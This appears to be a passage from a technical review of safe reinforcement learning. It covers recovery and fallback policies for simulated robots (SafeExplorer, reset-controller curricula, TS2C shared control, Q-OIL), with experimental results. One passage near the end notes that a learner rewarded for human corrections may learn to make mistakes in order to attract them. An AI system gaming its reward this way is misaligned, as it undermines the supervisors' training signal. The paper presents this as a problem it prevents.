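For continuous actions, such as motor torques, the ratio is between probability densities. A deterministic fallback always chooses one exact torque in a given state, so it has no density and the ratio is undefined, which clipping large weights can't fix.

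A fallback that varies its actions at random does have a density, but the weights may still be useless. In the HalfCheetah task described below, the weighted data were never worth more than 0.5% of the recovery steps they came from. Weighting also adds a term for the learner's choices in states where it has no control, so the result isn't the gradient of the joint return. In tests with a randomised recovery policy, training with clipped weights gave 40% less reward than masking on one task and 7% less on another, with no clear difference on the third.

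### A widening safe region and selective imitation

SafeExplorer uses the robot's height and tilt to measure how far it is from an upright pose, and the recovery policy takes over when this distance exceeds a limit d. The limit grows steadily during training, so the learner at first controls the robot only when it is almost perfectly upright, and later keeps control when the robot leans much further.

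The value of d matters a lot on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. With d fixed at a quarter of its maximum, the robot fell only 4 times but got a reward of 990, about what it gets for standing still. With d fixed at the maximum, it fell 25,700 times and got 469. With the widening region, it fell 866 times and got 2,698. On Go1, a model of a commercial four-legged robot, fixing d at half the maximum worked at least as well as the widening region, with 390 falls instead of 830 and almost the same reward. The main benefit of the widening region on Go1 was that it removed the need to search for a good fixed limit.

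Masking gives the learner no direct instruction on what to do outside the safe region. SafeExplorer therefore also trains the learner to imitate the recovery policy, but only in interventions that returned the robot to the safe region, not in those that ended in a fall. This filter is crude because it may keep bad actions from a lucky rescue and discard good ones from a failed attempt.

SafeExplorer also calculates the value of a state in which the recovery policy takes over, instead of relying on the learned prediction. Recovery steps earn no reward during training, so a successful rescue that lasts k steps has the value

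V(s) = γᵏ V(s′)

where s′ is the state in which the learner regains control. With γ = 0.99 and a value of 100 at that point, a 5-step rescue is worth 95 and a 159-step rescue is worth 20. These are close to the average lengths on HalfCheetah and Ant, so leaving the safe region costs the learner much more on Ant. The formula is exact only if neither the robot's physics nor the recovery policy involves chance.

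### Fewer falls, and where the others went

Daneshmand and colleagues tested SafeExplorer on three simulated robots, HalfCheetah (which runs in a two-dimensional world), Ant and Go1. The table gives the number of falls, averaged over ten training runs with different random seeds. Its last column also includes falls during the recovery policy's own training.

| Robot | Falls with standard PPO | Falls with SafeExplorer | Reduction, given an existing recovery policy | Reduction, counting the recovery policy's training |
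|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,899 | 15.3 | 255 times | 21.3 times |
| Ant | 37,600 | 866 | 43 times | 2.0 times |
| Go1 | 17,458 | 830 | 21 times | 2.8 times |

SafeExplorer matched or exceeded PPO's reward on all three tasks. The relevant reduction depends on where the recovery policy comes from. On Ant, training the recovery policy caused 17,723 falls, about 20 times as many as SafeExplorer's own training. These falls may do little harm if they happen in a simulator or a padded rig, and many projects can share one recovery policy. If 40 training runs share it, the reductions are 200-fold, 29-fold and 18-fold.

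Counting the recovery policy's training also changes the comparison with CPO, a standard algorithm for cost budgets that uses no fallback policy. CPO fell 17 times on HalfCheetah and 838 times on Ant, about as often as SafeExplorer when that training is counted. It earned less reward than SafeExplorer on both tasks, and less than half as much on Ant. It did badly on Go1, with 37,364 falls.

The recovery policy for Ant was the least reliable, with about 8.7% of its interventions ending in a fall, compared with 0.2% on HalfCheetah and at most 3% on Go1. Two other ways of using the same recovery policy, adapted from earlier methods including Recovery RL, caused more falls on Ant than PPO did without a recovery policy. Both adaptations used SafeExplorer's distance rule to decide when the recovery policy took over, so they don't show how the original methods would have performed.

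Further tests on Ant added SafeExplorer's components one at a time:

| Method on Ant | Reward | Falls |
|---|---|---|
| PPO without a recovery policy | 259 | 37,600 |
| Recovery policy, no masking | 1,364 | 4,505 |
| Masking | 222 | 50,011 |
| Masking and calculated recovery values | 174 | 35,481 |
| All of these and imitation of successful rescues | 2,698 | 866 |

The third and fourth rows are averages of five runs, and the others are averages of ten. Masking alone did much worse than the biased update it replaced, so correcting the bias was not enough. In a separate set of ten runs, masking and imitation without the calculated values did about as well as the full method. Imitation without masking failed, with 24,584 falls, because the updates at recovery steps became enormous. The success on Ant therefore came from combining masking with imitation.

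Imitation also seems to have helped the recovery policy succeed more often. The same recovery policy prevented a fall in 91.3% of interventions in one run of the full method, but in only 70.4% in a run without imitation. With imitation, the learner had apparently learned to avoid states from which the policy couldn't prevent a fall. A fallback's failure rate therefore depends partly on the learner, and can change during training.

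### Testing a fallback before using it

A weak recovery policy can do more harm than having none. Daneshmand and colleagues showed this on Walker2D, a simulated two-legged robot that falls easily, by changing only the recovery policy.

| Recovery policy | Near-falls it rescued in a separate test | Falls during training | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard PPO) | Not applicable | 37,954 | 848 |
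| Best | 97% | 9,634 | 636 |
| Second | 72% | 120,080 | 29 |
| Weakest | 58% | 115,608 | 30 |

The two weaker policies caused about three times as many falls as PPO, and the robot learned almost nothing. The risk of a fall builds up with repeated use, even for a policy that rescues the robot 72% of the time. If the recovery policy takes over ten times in an episode and each rescue is independent, the robot has a 74% chance of surviving all ten with the best policy, 4% with the second best and 0.4% with the weakest. Frequent takeovers also give the learner less practice at keeping its balance.

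Even with the best policy, reward was 25% lower than with PPO. It fell from 636 to 260 when the recovery policy was switched off after training, so the learner had come to depend on that policy.

The separate test in the table is a screening procedure that Daneshmand and colleagues recommend before any task training:

1. Let a robot without a recovery policy walk until it crosses the limit at which the recovery policy would take over, and save that state. Repeat this until there are 200 states.
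2. Check that the robot would usually fall from these states without help. On Walker2D, it did so 88% to 97% of the time, within about 20 steps.
3. Start the candidate recovery policy from each saved state and count how often it returns the robot to the safe region. This percentage is its catch rate.

The catch rate predicted which recovery policy would help, but the reward each policy had earned in its own training did not. With 200 states, the margin of error is about 2 percentage points for a catch rate of 97% and 6 for one of 72%, which is small enough to tell the two apart. But the evidence comes from three policies on one robot, and none had a catch rate between 72% and 97%, so the minimum acceptable rate is unknown. On a real robot, the screening could itself do damage, because a policy with a catch rate of 72% would let the robot fall 56 times in 200 attempts.

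A high catch rate also helps little if the fallback takes over too late or not at all. In earlier Walker2D runs, the best recovery policy passed the screening with a catch rate of 96% to 99%, yet falls dropped by only about 7% to 13% compared with PPO. The distance rule caused this. By its measure, a robot that simply sank to the ground never got further than about 0.55 from the upright pose, and the limit soon grew beyond that, so the recovery policy never took over. In the runs with this rule, 61% of falls happened in episodes without any takeover. The better results in the table came after the researchers rescaled height and tilt so that both reached a distance of about 1 at the point of falling.

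### Reset controllers that teach bad habits

A fallback policy can reliably rescue a learner and still do little to help it learn. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction* (Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem with reset controllers, which move a learner from a dangerous state to a safe one but use no information about its task.

One of their tests used a hard version of Frozen Lake. A soft reset returned the learner to the square it had just left, and a hard reset returned it to the start. Learners with only soft resets found the goal but then stopped improving, because they relied on recovering from mistakes in a way the real task didn't allow. Learners with only hard resets didn't explore enough to reach the goal. Starting with soft resets and switching to hard ones worked best.

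The other test used Lunar Lander, where the learner has to land a spacecraft on a flat pad surrounded by rough ground it can't sense. A narrow funnel-shaped boundary kept the craft close to the route to the pad, and a wide one let it stray further. Crossing either boundary triggered a reset. The table gives averages for ten learners.

| Boundary during training | Failures during training | Success rate after training | Failure rate after training |
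|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,228.8 | 90.1% | 7.9% |
| Narrow | 1.0 | 72.4% | 30.0% |
| Wide | 3.4 | 81.4% | 17.6% |
| Narrow, then wide | 1.6 | 88.4% | 10.5% |

The narrow boundary made learning fast at first, but the learner saw too little of the environment and soon stopped improving. The wide boundary made learning slow. Switching from one to the other gave nearly the same final success rate as unprotected training, with about 770 times fewer failures during learning.

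The last column matters too, because the resets were not available after training. Learners trained only with the narrow boundary had almost no failures during training but failed in 30% of landings afterward. Anyone who counted only training failures would have chosen the worst final policy.

Which boundary worked better also depended on the learner. Learners with a smaller neural network reached a final success rate of 83.3% with the narrow boundary and 67.4% with the wide one. The combined schedule still worked well for them, although Turchetta and colleagues had developed it on learners with the larger network. To find such a schedule, their program has to train a series of learners, 30 in the case of Frozen Lake, and compare the results.

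### When an imperfect teacher should intervene

Some fallbacks also try to do the task, so they can step in when the learner is about to lose reward as well as when it is in danger. The simplest rule is for the fallback, or teacher, to intervene whenever the learner's action differs too much from its own. If the teacher is mediocre, this rule also blocks improvements. Xue, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations*, give the example of a car behind a slow vehicle. The learner tries to overtake, but the teacher would stay behind, so the teacher takes over every time and the car never overtakes.

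Their method, TS2C (Teacher-Student Shared Control), compares expected returns instead. The teacher intervenes in state s if

V_teacher(s) − Q_teacher(s, learner's action) > ε

V_teacher is the return if the teacher acts from now on, and Q_teacher is the return if the learner takes one action and the teacher acts afterwards. SAILR makes a similar comparison for the risk of failure.

Suppose ε is 1.2 and following the slow vehicle is worth 10. If pulling out to overtake is worth 11, the learner may do it. If swerving towards the barrier is worth 2, the difference of 8 exceeds ε, so the teacher takes over.

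A weak teacher can still hold the learner back, because Q_teacher is the value of an action if the teacher drives the rest of the manoeuvre. If the teacher would brake halfway through overtaking, Q_teacher for pulling out might be only 7, and the teacher would block it even if the learner could have overtaken safely.

In practice, ten neural networks estimate these values from data collected while the teacher drives. The teacher also takes over if the networks' estimates for the learner's action disagree strongly. The learner loses a point for the step before each intervention, to discourage it from relying on the teacher.

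Xue and colleagues prove that the expected return under shared control is at most ε / (1 − γ) below the teacher's. With ε = 1.2 and γ = 0.99, as in their experiments, that is 120 points, in a driving task where reaching the destination earns a bonus of 20. A similar bound limits harm under shared control to the teacher's own harm plus an allowance, which grows if shared control earns more reward than the teacher. A teacher that often crashes would make this bound very weak, although the paper describes the safety guarantee as unaffected by the teacher's performance.

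The experiments are more encouraging. In a driving simulator, TS2C learned about equally well with good, medium and poor teachers, and surpassed the weaker ones. EGPO, which intervenes when the student's action differs from the teacher's, did much worse with the medium and poor teachers and caused more crashes and lane departures during training. Each method ran only four times per teacher. EGPO did best in a simple pendulum task, where small corrections to the teacher's actions were enough.

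Human teachers are also imperfect. In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar et al., 2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot on three manipulation tasks. They tended to step in when the robot had stopped making progress, rather than after a single bad action. Their corrections were worse than both the actions of a well-trained policy and those in human demonstrations of the whole task.

Q-OIL therefore treats a correction as a hint about what to explore and gives the learner a bonus for the corrected step. If ordinary Q-learning updates pass this bonus back, the learner may also start making mistakes to attract corrections. For example, with a bonus of 1 and γ of 0.9, the mistake that caused the intervention gains 0.9 in value.

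To prevent this, Q-OIL keeps two sets of value estimates. One includes the bonus and guides the learner's behaviour. The other includes only the task's own reward, and both sets use it to value later states. As a result, the bonus raises the value of the corrected action but not of the mistake before it. As the learner improves, people intervene less and the bonus gradually has less influence. In simulation and on real robots, Q-OIL achieved success rates 10% to 50% higher than competing methods.
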